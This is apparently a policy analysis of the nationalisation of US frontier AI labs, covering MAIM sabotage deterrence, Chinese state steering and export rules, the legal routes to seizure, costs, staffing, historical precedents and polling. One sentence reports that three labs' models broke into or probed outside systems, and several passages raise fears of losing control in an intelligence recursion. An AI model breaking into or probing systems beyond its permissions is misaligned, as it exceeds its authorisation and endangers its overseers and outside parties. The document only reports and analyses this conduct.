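A security rule for every lab would also remove a competitive reason to neglect security. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe security at most labs as remarkably lax and say that fixing it would take a lot of time and effort. A lab that does this alone may fall behind its rivals, whereas a common standard would slow them all. There is enough money in AI that the companies would probably pay to comply rather than leave the market. Aschenbrenner may still be right that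 no private company could keep out a determined Chinese operation.

### Sabotage

China might sabotage an American project instead of copying it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a public Manhattan Project for superintelligence would invite sabotage, because no great power would stand by while a rival built something that could dominate it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

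"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the likely standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that saw a rival nearing superintelligence could secretly sabotage the project, launch open cyberattacks on it or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If each side expects the other to do this, neither has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence alone.

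MAIM is a threat to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge after an attack. MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who did the damage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is credible because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, and because powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

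*Superintelligence Strategy* gives priority to deterring an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI. Rivals would fear both that the country running one might gain a runaway lead and that it might lose control of the result.

The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it has little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined government would have to divert money from research to protection. They add that it might choose a less risky method if it knew which methods would provoke an attack.

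Other critics of MAIM worry about timing and mistaken attacks. David Abecassis, who helped write the blueprint for a middle-power project, thinks an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, which would give a rival too little time to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts put it at months to years. Jason Ross Arnold points out that governments can't see each other's progress clearly, so one might attack a project that wasn't dangerous. The reply is that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, with or without MAIM. That is only partly convincing, because a policy of striking early makes a false alarm more dangerous.

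Better security could also make the standoff worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if a project became very hard to hack or sabotage, its rivals could stop it only by threatening missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise governments not to harden their projects in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation. That advice conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan for heavily protected data centres. In principle, a government could guard its model weights against theft while leaving its data centres open to sabotage, but a rival might not be able to tell this from protection against both.

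Five private labs racing towards superintelligence would probably alarm China too, and satellites can see their data centres just as well. A merger would add an official statement of intent. It would also create a more tempting target, because if China sabotaged one of five competing labs, the other four would carry on.

The case for MAIM rests mostly on reasoning about what governments would rationally do. Hendrycks and Khoja's main precedent for disrupting a rival's project is the American effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The United States could act against Iran with far less fear of retaliation than if it bombed a data centre in China.

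### How China steers its labs

If the US merged its AI labs, whether China did the same would depend partly on how much control its government already has over Chinese labs. The Cairo Review describes a system in which the state directs private labs without needing to own them.

Chinese companies have to file and register their models with the authorities, who can review their cybersecurity and use of data. State-owned companies build large computing platforms, and officials can influence who uses them. The government is also a major customer, so it can reward labs that build what it wants. Party and government officials can also give companies informal guidance.

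The current five-year plan extends this approach, covering government purchases of computing services, compute leasing, model evaluation and the management of AI risks from development to use. At the same time, a 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private companies in the economy. A takeover could drive away researchers and damage the fierce competition and commercial ties that the labs depend on.

This control can extend to companies that have moved their headquarters abroad. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, recounts how the start-up Manus, which made a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, and in April 2026 the government banned the deal without taking the company over. Manus announced in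 August that it was independent again.

According to an essay in the Cairo Review, Beijing would probably consider harsher measures if a lab became indispensable and refused to follow guidance, if a model caused a serious security or political incident, or if labs moved their computing or ownership out of the state's reach. New sanctions or a crisis over Taiwan could have the same effect, as could evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with interests of their own. Even then, according to the essay, Beijing would probably tighten licences, require government access and take control of compute before formally seizing any lab.

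Beijing might see a single American project as that sort of evidence. China could respond by using powers it already has to direct its best researchers and chips to one team. Americans might find this hard to detect, because the Chinese labs could keep their names and owners.

### The October export rules

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government published a draft that would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents designed for uses such as national defence.

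According to 荣, other large models would face restrictions if they used at least 10^26 computing operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. Technology that developers had already made public would be exempt. The rules would therefore apply to ERNIE 5.0, a closed model, but not to the open versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

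The government took comments until 15 November, but exporters had to register straight away. Within a week, 上游新闻's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese labs, had registered.

The draft would give the state more say over who can take a model's technology abroad, but it would not merge the labs or dictate what they train. This fits the Cairo Review's description of state steering, although the rules are stricter than an exporter of ordinary software would expect.

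Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, saw it as a sign that the trade truce between the United States and China was fragile. She warned in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) that Washington might soon retaliate. On 21 October the ministry objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

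Four months earlier, the US government had used export controls to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Both governments presented their restrictions as security measures.

### How each side reads the other

A Cairo Review essay argues that the greatest danger is that each government will mistake the other's partial control for full militarisation. Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, and the company's engineers working inside the NSA, as proof that Washington would not let a private lab's values override national security. American analysts often treat Chinese labs as if the state owned them. Yet the essay found no evidence that those labs were deeply involved in China's military industry, whereas American labs were openly supplying the Pentagon.

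A single project would make the Chinese interpretation correct, and it could also hurt American companies abroad. The essay expects the suspension of Fable 5 to make some foreign customers prefer Chinese open models, which Washington can't switch off. Customers would have even more reason to worry if the US government ran the only American frontier developer.

Talks could reduce some of these fears. Officials considered a dialogue on frontier AI at the presidential summit in Beijing in May 2026. After Xi Jinping visited the United States in September, the two governments agreed to start AI talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security.

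Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. An essay in the Cairo Review, written before the dialogue began, predicted that it would do more to clarify the limits of cooperation than to produce breakthroughs. According to the essay, the best realistic outcome was narrow understandings on catastrophic risks, incident reporting and threats from non-state groups, while the race continued.

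An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither government would learn from it how many chips the other was using or whether the other had started an intelligence recursion. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested a global body for AI, perhaps including China, that would resemble the UN's nuclear inspectorate. If inspectors could reliably check large training runs in both countries, the two governments could agree to pause together, and the United States would not need a long lead before it could risk stopping.

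## Whether the government could lawfully take a lab and keep it working

A merger would help the United States in a race only if the merged labs kept producing good models. The government would need legal authority to take over the labs, money to pay for them, and researchers willing to work for the new owner.

### Seizure with compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". Courts interpret "public use" very broadly, so a lab's owners could expect little protection from that requirement. The property can be patents, copyrights or company shares as well as land (Porcaro, 2026, *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*).

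The amendment doesn't let the president take anything on his own, though. Congress has to authorise the taking. It could pass a law covering one company or every lab above a certain size, and use the same law to provide the money and decide who would run the labs. This is the slowest route and the hardest to challenge. Most of the lawsuits after that would probably be about the price.

Porcaro gives the example of a company with 100 million shares trading at $2. Taking all of them would cost about $200 million, although shareholders might argue that an ordinary buyer would have had to pay a premium. The government could instead take 51 per cent for $102 million and dismiss the directors. The remaining shareholders might then sue, claiming that the government had in effect taken their shares too. They would have a good case if the government shut the company down, but a weaker one if it ran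 the business much as before.

Compensation can cover a business's customer relationships as well as its buildings and machines. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in 1949 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owner rent for the plant and payment for the value of its customer routes. A lab that lost its customers under temporary state control could make a similar claim for a much larger sum.

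### Truman and the steel mills

On 8 April 1952, a few hours before a national steel strike was due to start, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman said a stoppage would endanger them. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on behalf of the United States, and the companies sued.

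The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the steel mills had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had given it to Truman. Commanding the armed forces did not entitle him to take over factories at home to prevent a strike. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents a similar power and decided against it.

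Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had approved his action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when he went against its wishes. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group.

A president who seized OpenAI by executive order would probably lose for the same reason. In 1952 two laws allowed some seizures, but Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met their conditions. One was Title II of the Defense Production Act, which let the president requisition property. Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

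The other law, a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president take possession of a plant, in return for compensation, if the owner refuses certain military orders. This may be the closest existing power to one for seizing a lab. But the section covers orders for "articles or materials", and government lawyers would have to persuade a judge that this includes access to an AI model.

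Even a clear court victory might come too late for a lab. The Supreme Court decided the steel case quickly, in 55 days, and the companies got their mills back in working order. If officials held a lab for that long, they could copy the weights on the first day, and no judge could later be sure that every copy was gone. The owners would therefore ask within hours for a temporary order blocking the seizure. The steel companies also asked for one, and the first judge refused.

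### What the Defense Production Act covers

Without Title II, the Defense Production Act is mainly a law about orders and contracts. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers that people tend to confuse. The president can use the first to put a government order ahead of a company's other orders, which agencies do routinely, including for software. Under the second, he can make a company accept a contract and can decide how it distributes its goods, services and facilities. The government has barely used the power over distribution since the Korean War, when it rationed metals such as copper and aluminium.

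An order for computing time from Microsoft or Amazon would have a strong legal basis because both companies already sell it. Taking half of everyone's chips for a national project would depend on the second power, which courts have hardly tested. The Act also protects companies from lawsuits when they break other contracts to obey an order, so a hospital or bank that lost its cloud service would have trouble recovering its losses from the supplier.

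Orders to a lab become harder to defend the further they go beyond its existing products. The government could probably get early access to a model that Anthropic already sells. Its power to demand the same model without the contractual limits on use, which is probably what the Pentagon meant by its threat in February 2026, is more doubtful. The government would argue that it was buying the same product on different terms, and Anthropic would argue that it doesn't sell such a product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government here.

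Forcing a lab to retrain a model would be harder still. The current regulations generally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A lab could also argue that its training choices are speech protected by the First Amendment, a question courts have not settled. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and in one case a judge refused to order it. The FBI was relying on a weaker law, so the comparison helps the labs only a little.

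A lab that defied a valid order would risk criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expects it to obey under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, a process that can take only days. Officials may not need to win in court, since a believable threat could persuade a company to comply. But such an order would not give the government the company's shares or a vote on its board.

These powers also end if Congress does not renew the Defense Production Act. The Act lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. Congress had set it to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), but Trump used it again on 22 October to expand oil production, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). During a lapse, agencies cannot sign new priority contracts but can arguably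 keep ordering under old ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's note *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A project that took years and relied on the Act would need Congress to keep renewing it.

### Emergency powers and buying shares

Declaring a national emergency lets a president use particular powers that Congress has put in other laws, but it gives him no general power to take companies. The best known of these laws is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which deals with foreign threats and property in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use it far more easily against the shares that Singapore's GIC holds in Anthropic than against those of its American founders. The Supreme Court has also become wary of broad readings of emergency laws. It struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, partly because it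 doubts that Congress grants vast powers in vague language.

The Communications Act of 1934 also lets the president take control of wire communications facilities after he proclaims a war or the threat of one. Congress had telephones and telegraphs in mind, and it is unclear whether a data centre counts as one of these facilities.

Buying shares avoids most of these disputes because the sellers agree to the sale, but the government can only spend money that Congress has made available. Most of the money for the Intel stake came from grants that Congress had already approved for chipmaking. In 2025 the Pentagon used the Defense Production Act to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, a mining company. The same sum would buy less than 0.02 per cent of Anthropic. Even with unlimited money, the government could not buy control on the stock market, because Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's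 foundation hold the decisive votes.

### What a lab would cost

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. By 3 December it was worth close to $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest funding values it at $1.25 trillion. The table compares these valuations with the roughly $200 billion a year that Congress oversees for all research and development, according to an estimate in Schneier on Security.

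| What the government takes | Rough cost | Years of the federal research budget |
|---|---|---|
| All of Anthropic | $2.2 trillion | 11 |
| All of OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | 6 |
| Both companies | $3.45 trillion | 17 |
| 51 per cent of the shares in both, without control of either board | $1.76 trillion | 9 |
| Anthropic's computing for one year | About $70 billion | About a third |
| The two special shares that control Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown |

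Buying both companies would cost about half of what the federal government spends in a year. The government would get valuable businesses in return, and it could pay the shareholders in bonds instead of cash. But taxpayers would then carry the risk that the businesses lost value, and these prices move quickly. Anthropic's shares traded at about $82 in late November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), and at $122 on 3 December. Courts usually base compensation on the market price on the day of the taking, so waiting those nine days would have added about $700 billion to the cost.

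Under Porcaro's idea, in the last row of the table, the government could seize only the founders' special share and a second special share that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint most of the directors. It would leave every other investor's shares alone. Neither special share carries a claim on profits, so the compensation might be far below the company's market value. The ordinary shareholders might have a weak case for payment because they would still own their shares, and the prospectus warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests.

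This would be a bargain only if the courts accepted it. Control of a $2.2 trillion company is worth a lot, and the other shares might crash on the news, which would give thousands of investors a reason to sue. Porcaro concedes that judges might be sceptical of such a novel approach. A president would still need authority from Congress, however low the price.

If the government took only compute, it would pay something like rent. The figure for Anthropic is the amount the company owes over the coming year, nearly all of it for computing. The government would get machines but no model or research team, so this would make sense only if it had its own developers or could hire some.

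If the government waited for a lab to fail, it would pay shareholders less, perhaps almost nothing. OpenAI seems more likely than Anthropic to need rescuing. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, though the companies' accounts are hard to compare. But the government would still have to pay suppliers to keep the machines running. It might also wait for years and then get a lab that had already lost its best people. Officials could be tempted to hasten the failure with investigations and threats. Courts try to ignore a fall in price that the planned seizure caused, but shareholders might struggle to prove the connection.

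### What the state would hold afterwards

On the first day, the government would have the weights, the code, the training data and a large number of contracts. The weights would start to lose value almost at once. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who has done technical work at a frontier lab, expects a seized model to fall behind its commercial rivals within three months. Within a year, hobbyists might be able to run something as good on their own machines. To stay at the frontier, the government would have to keep training new models.

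No manual explains how to keep a lab working, and much of the most useful knowledge exists only in people's heads. According to jhallard, labs rely on judgement and a surprising amount of luck, and their staff often can't say why one experiment worked and another failed. Officials could give a lab's training methods to a different team, but some would work only with the original model's design.

A government that owned Anthropic would also have to rent computing capacity from Google, one of the lab's main competitors. OpenAI buys more of its chips and servers directly, so taking it over would bring the government more hardware. In both cases, much of the equipment sits in data centres that also serve other customers, so officials could not simply seal the buildings and appoint a new manager. The Cairo Review adds that the labs depend on energy deals and on companies that distribute their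 products, and it expects these ties to lead Washington to avoid a direct takeover for as long as possible.

### Who would stay

A researcher near the very top of the field can earn 50 times as much as a good one, by jhallard's estimate. Meta has offered some people packages worth tens of millions of dollars, while the main federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year. California courts generally don't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so researchers could quickly leave for a rival.

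Congress could fix the pay problem by exempting the lab from civil service rules or hiring a contractor to run it. Making people want to stay would be harder. Many leading researchers are already rich enough to stop working, and jhallard thinks they care more about the mission, prestige and interesting problems than about another million dollars. Meta's experience partly supports this. It hired many star researchers, yet in November 2026 its Muse Wonder model still scored well below Anthropic's best model on a leading independent index.

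Some staff have refused military work before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google let the contract expire. But it dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Anthropic's engineers have worked inside the NSA. Most staff evidently accept some government work, but this doesn't show how they would react if the government owned their lab and removed the limits they had helped to set.

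The essay by jhallard describes a hypothetical takeover that goes wrong. The government forces a lab to remove the refusals from its model. The staff take twice as long as usual to deliver the new version. Three or four important people leave, and the managers spend months reorganising the teams to cover for them. Investors get scared, and the lab can no longer pay for its computing. The government has to rescue it in exchange for seats on the board, and ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

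The events of 2026 are evidence against part of this story. Investors were not scared away after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March and the Commerce Department switched off its best models in June. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made the largest stock market debut in history in November, and that its shares opened 34 per cent above the offer price. But neither government measure forced staff to build something they objected to, which is how the decline in the story starts.

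The government has some influence over individual researchers. Many hold visas, and officials could speed up or delay their renewals. But security clearance requirements would shut many of the same people out of the project.

Staff may also lose their bargaining power as AI takes over more research. A lab that needs 200 irreplaceable people can collapse under pressure, but one run by 15 executives and a lot of software would look more like an ordinary defence contractor. If so, the government could get a working lab by waiting. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year, though that may reflect rapid sales growth more than automation.

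### The railways, 1917 to 1920

The United States has taken over a working industry before and kept it running. In the winter of 1917, after the country entered the First World War, loaded freight cars jammed the lines to the Atlantic ports. The railway companies were competitors, and antitrust law discouraged them from sharing cars and routes. A 1916 law allowed the president to take over transport in wartime. Woodrow Wilson used it to take control of the railways on 28 December 1917 and put his treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge.

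Congress settled the compensation three months later. Each railway would receive a yearly rent equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, and the government promised to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty. McAdoo sent freight by the most direct routes, pooled the cars, ordered standard locomotives and raised wages. Most of the experienced managers kept working, and nearly two million employees had little reason to leave, since the government also ran almost every other large railway.

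Costs rose faster than fares and freight charges, and the government lost more than $1 billion in 26 months. McAdoo asked for five more years of control, and the rail unions wanted permanent public ownership. Congress refused both and returned the railroads to their owners on 1 March 1920, under stricter regulation.

Two of the conditions that made this possible are missing in AI. Railway technology changed slowly, so a line that went two years without improvements could still carry trains, while an AI model from 26 months ago is badly out of date. The rent formula would also fail, because OpenAI and Anthropic both made operating losses in the latest quarter and an average of past income might give their shareholders nothing. Congress would have to put a price on future profits.

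The lesson about staffing is more useful. If the government took over one lab, its researchers could quit and join another. If it took over all of them, as Wilson did with the main railways, researchers who quit would have to go abroad, start again or leave the field.

### The nuclear monopoly after 1946

The government had no established nuclear industry to take over, because it had built the industry itself during the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly every plant able to produce it. Anyone who already held such material was entitled to compensation. The Act also abolished patents on nuclear weapons and made information about them secret as soon as anyone produced it.

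Private organisations still did most of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. This let the government own everything without putting every scientist on a civil service salary. Even so, many scientists left Los Alamos for universities after the war, and the laboratory took time to recover.

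The monopoly was practical because fissile material was scarce and very hard to make, and because the government was the only serious customer. That changed when companies became interested in nuclear electricity. In 1954 Congress let them own reactors under licence, partly to keep the United States from falling behind other countries in civilian nuclear power. A 1964 law let them own the fuel too, though the government kept the weapons.

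Frontier AI already has the commercial market that nuclear power lacked in 1946, and the same model can both write emails and search a foreign network for weaknesses. Congress therefore could not reserve the military technology for the state without also taking over or shutting down a large civilian business.

It could, however, copy the ban without the purchase. A law might forbid private companies to train models above a certain size but let them keep selling the ones they have. Courts are much less likely to award compensation when a law restricts what owners can do with their property than when the government takes it, unless the restriction wipes out nearly all of the property's value. The companies would fight the law in court, and their share prices would probably collapse. The government could then hire whole research teams through a contractor, as it did at Los Alamos, and order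 computing time under the Defense Production Act. It would pay far less than $3.45 trillion, but investors would bear much of the loss, and the researchers could still refuse the jobs.

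## What the public wants

Congress would have to authorise almost any lawful takeover of a lab, so public opinion could push nationalisation forward or stop it. Polls from 2026 seem to support both possibilities. In June, 69 per cent of Americans backed moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund, but in July only 19 per cent of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to own part of an American company.

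Much of the confusion comes from conflating four things people may want: a share of the money AI makes, rules for the companies that build it, slower development, or AI built by the state. Someone who would like a yearly cheque from OpenAI's profits may not want the government to train models.

### Where the 69 per cent came from

The figure comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which polled 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June. Verasight included adults of all ages, including people over 65, and weighted the answers to match the whole adult population. CNBC wrongly referred to "US workers", and TechRadar's Cawley (2026) called them employees in *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half*. The survey also can't show that "more and more" people agree, because Verasight gave no earlier figure for comparison. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans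 back public ownership of big AI firms*, described the sample correctly and warned that the wording might have affected the result.

Verasight tested how question wording affects answers by varying whether the senator behind a proposal was named. Half of the sample read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", while the other half read the same question with Bernie Sanders's name in it.

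| Answer | "A Senator" (849 people) | Bernie Sanders (841 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

The 69 per cent figure comes from half of the sample and has a margin of error of about four points. Total support was lower, at 64 per cent, when the question named Sanders, but the five-point gap between two groups this size could be chance.

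Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) breaks down support for the proposal by party. When Sanders was not named, 82 per cent of Democrats, 77 per cent of independents and 59 per cent of Republicans supported it. When he was named, Republican support fell to 48 per cent, a drop large enough that it is probably real.

These were first reactions, since Sanders introduced his bill on the day the survey began and few people can have read much about it. The question offered no "don't know" option and did not mention public votes, board seats or the losses to existing shareholders, who include people with retirement savings. The most common answer was "somewhat support". The survey shows that the idea doesn't put most people off, but it doesn't show how many would still support it after a year of advertisements against it.

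### "The American public" and "the federal government"

In CNBC's All-America poll, which Opinion Today (2026) summarised in July, 19 per cent of respondents said it was appropriate for the federal government to own a portion of US-based companies, 49 per cent said it was not, and 32 per cent were undecided.

Verasight asked about AI companies, which many people distrust, while CNBC asked about American companies in general and let respondents say they were undecided. The description of the owner may matter as much as either of these differences. A fund that belongs to the American public sounds as if it belongs to the respondent, whereas federal ownership may bring to mind politicians and officials. Both descriptions fit the Sanders bill, under which the Treasury would receive the shares and presidential appointees would vote them.

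Public opinion followed a similar pattern on Intel in August 2025. Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 23 per cent of voters thought it appropriate for the government to take a significant stake in a private company, yet 43 per cent favoured the Intel stake and 38 per cent opposed it. Voters also wanted the government to sell the stock as quickly as possible, by 43 per cent to 32. The Washington Times (2025) reported a smaller online poll of 600 people that presented the policy as a way to compete with China. The pollster found clear support in both parties.

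People seem more willing to accept the government taking a particular stake for a stated purpose than to accept state ownership as a general principle. That would help a president who wanted to buy into one lab during a crisis, but it would be less help to a fund that pays a yearly dividend, which needs to hold its shares for decades.

People who want a dividend from AI may not care whether it comes from shares. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a separate survey from early June, in which adults could choose as many AI policies as they liked from a list. The most popular choice was taxing AI companies to pay for a dividend, which 39.9 per cent selected. Only 8.7 per cent wanted policymakers to do nothing. A proposal can appear much more popular in a yes-or-no question than when people have alternatives.

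### Rules from a government they distrust

Rules for AI companies are more popular than public ownership and divide the parties less. In Verasight's June survey, 89 per cent supported making companies publish safety test results, and the same share supported independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release. Eighty-one per cent supported letting the federal government block a risky release, including 83 per cent of Democrats and 80 per cent of Republicans. These questions had no "don't know" option either, but other pollsters have found similar attitudes. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

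People are less sure who should have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies. When Verasight asked about such disputes in general, 49 per cent chose the government, 15 per cent chose the companies, and 35 per cent were not sure.

The survey began six days after the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5. Verasight also asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the model's safety. In its summary, the firm stresses that twice as many chose the government, by 30 per cent to 14. But 56 per cent said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion, though it was one of the most important tests so far of state power over AI.

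Voters can prefer the government to a company without having confidence in it. In a Fox News poll in January 2026, 63 per cent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. A later poll, described in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, found that 52 per cent saw Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future and 47 per cent chose big government. In 2019, 58 per cent had chosen the government and 35 per cent Big Tech.

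Party loyalty affects trust too. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do. This may be largely because of who is president, in which case the parties could swap places after the next election. Yet when Verasight asked who should have the final say, 53 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans picked the government. Many Democrats apparently want the government to have this power even while Donald Trump is president.

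Strong public support for AI rules could slow nationalisation. Voters who learn that a regulator can already block a dangerous model have less reason to want the government to buy the company that made it. The same support makes gradual control much easier, because most people in both parties already favour government testing and a power to block releases.

### Too fast, whatever China does

The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8 per cent found it too slow. Democrats were more worried than Republicans (76 per cent to 54 per cent).

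Other polls that year found almost the same total. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63 per cent, based on a February survey, and a YouGov poll for The Economist (2026) put it at 65 per cent at the end of May. The AP-NORC total was no higher, even though the interviews took place in the same month that three leading labs disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems. Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration to help bring about a government project, but these disclosures do not seem to have shifted public opinion much. The pollsters asked slightly different questions, so the comparison could hide small changes.

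Thinking AI is moving too fast doesn't commit anyone to a pause, and it need not mean that they would accept one at China's expense. Several polls have tested how much people care about that race. In the AP-NORC survey, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report for the Associated Press, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, with Republicans keener than Democrats. (This Sanders is a reporter, not the senator.)

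Verasight found a similar gap in June: 46 per cent were very concerned about AI systems that people can no longer control or shut down, while 25 per cent were very concerned about falling behind China and 35 per cent were not concerned about it at all. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that when Fox News asked voters to choose, 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage the risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Gizmodo reports that when people had to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and giving companies incentives to outcompete the rest of the world, nearly 60 per cent chose helping workers, as did half of Trump's 2024 voters.

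Both forced choices made racing sound bad. The Fox question made people choose between racing and managing risks, and the other question said racing might let companies profit while eliminating American jobs. People would probably answer differently if the choice were between a slowdown and Chinese control of the most powerful weapons. None of these polls asked whether the government should race to build AGI, so they can't show how people would react to a president who proposed this. They do suggest that he would have to persuade people that the race mattered before he could use it to win support for a project.

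### AI built by the state

There is little evidence that people want the state to build AI itself. The most direct evidence is a September 2026 poll of Democratic voters, described in *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) by People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank that commissioned the poll from the Center for Strategic Politics. The poll asked about public "ownership and operation" of several industries, which goes further than a fund that holds shares.

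Large majorities of the Democrats supported this for health care and the electricity grid, and a slight majority did for railways. For AI, the article says that far more supported it than opposed it, which suggests that many were undecided and that support may have been below half. The article later calls a leading government role in AI "overwhelmingly popular", which seems too strong. It also says nothing about Republicans, whose votes a project would probably need.

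Americans do accept public services in other areas. Change Research's *Voter Views on Public Services* (2026) surveyed 1,714 registered voters in June and found that majorities preferred a tax-funded public agency to a profit-making company for each of nine essential services. Support was highest for physical infrastructure. If that preference extends to AI, it should help plans for public data centres more than plans for public research labs. But the 24 per cent of adults who told Verasight that they never use AI tools may not see AI as an essential service.

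A project run by the Pentagon would meet more suspicion. In March 2026, the month Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people's concerns about AI included its use by the military. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that voters are also deeply sceptical of awarding federal AI contracts worth billions of dollars. Verasight's question about the final say concerned the safety of models and did not mention surveillance or weapons, so it doesn't show that the public sided with Hegseth against Anthropic.

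The table sets out what each attitude would mean for the main proposals.

| What people want | Evidence | Proposals it helps | Proposals it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share of the money | 69% support a public fund with half of AI companies' stock (Verasight) | Sanders's fund, OpenAI's 5 per cent gift, a tax that pays a dividend | Limits that would cut the companies' profits |
| Rules | 81% would let the government block a risky release (Verasight) | Licences and inspections for private labs, government testing | A takeover for the sake of safety, if rules would do |
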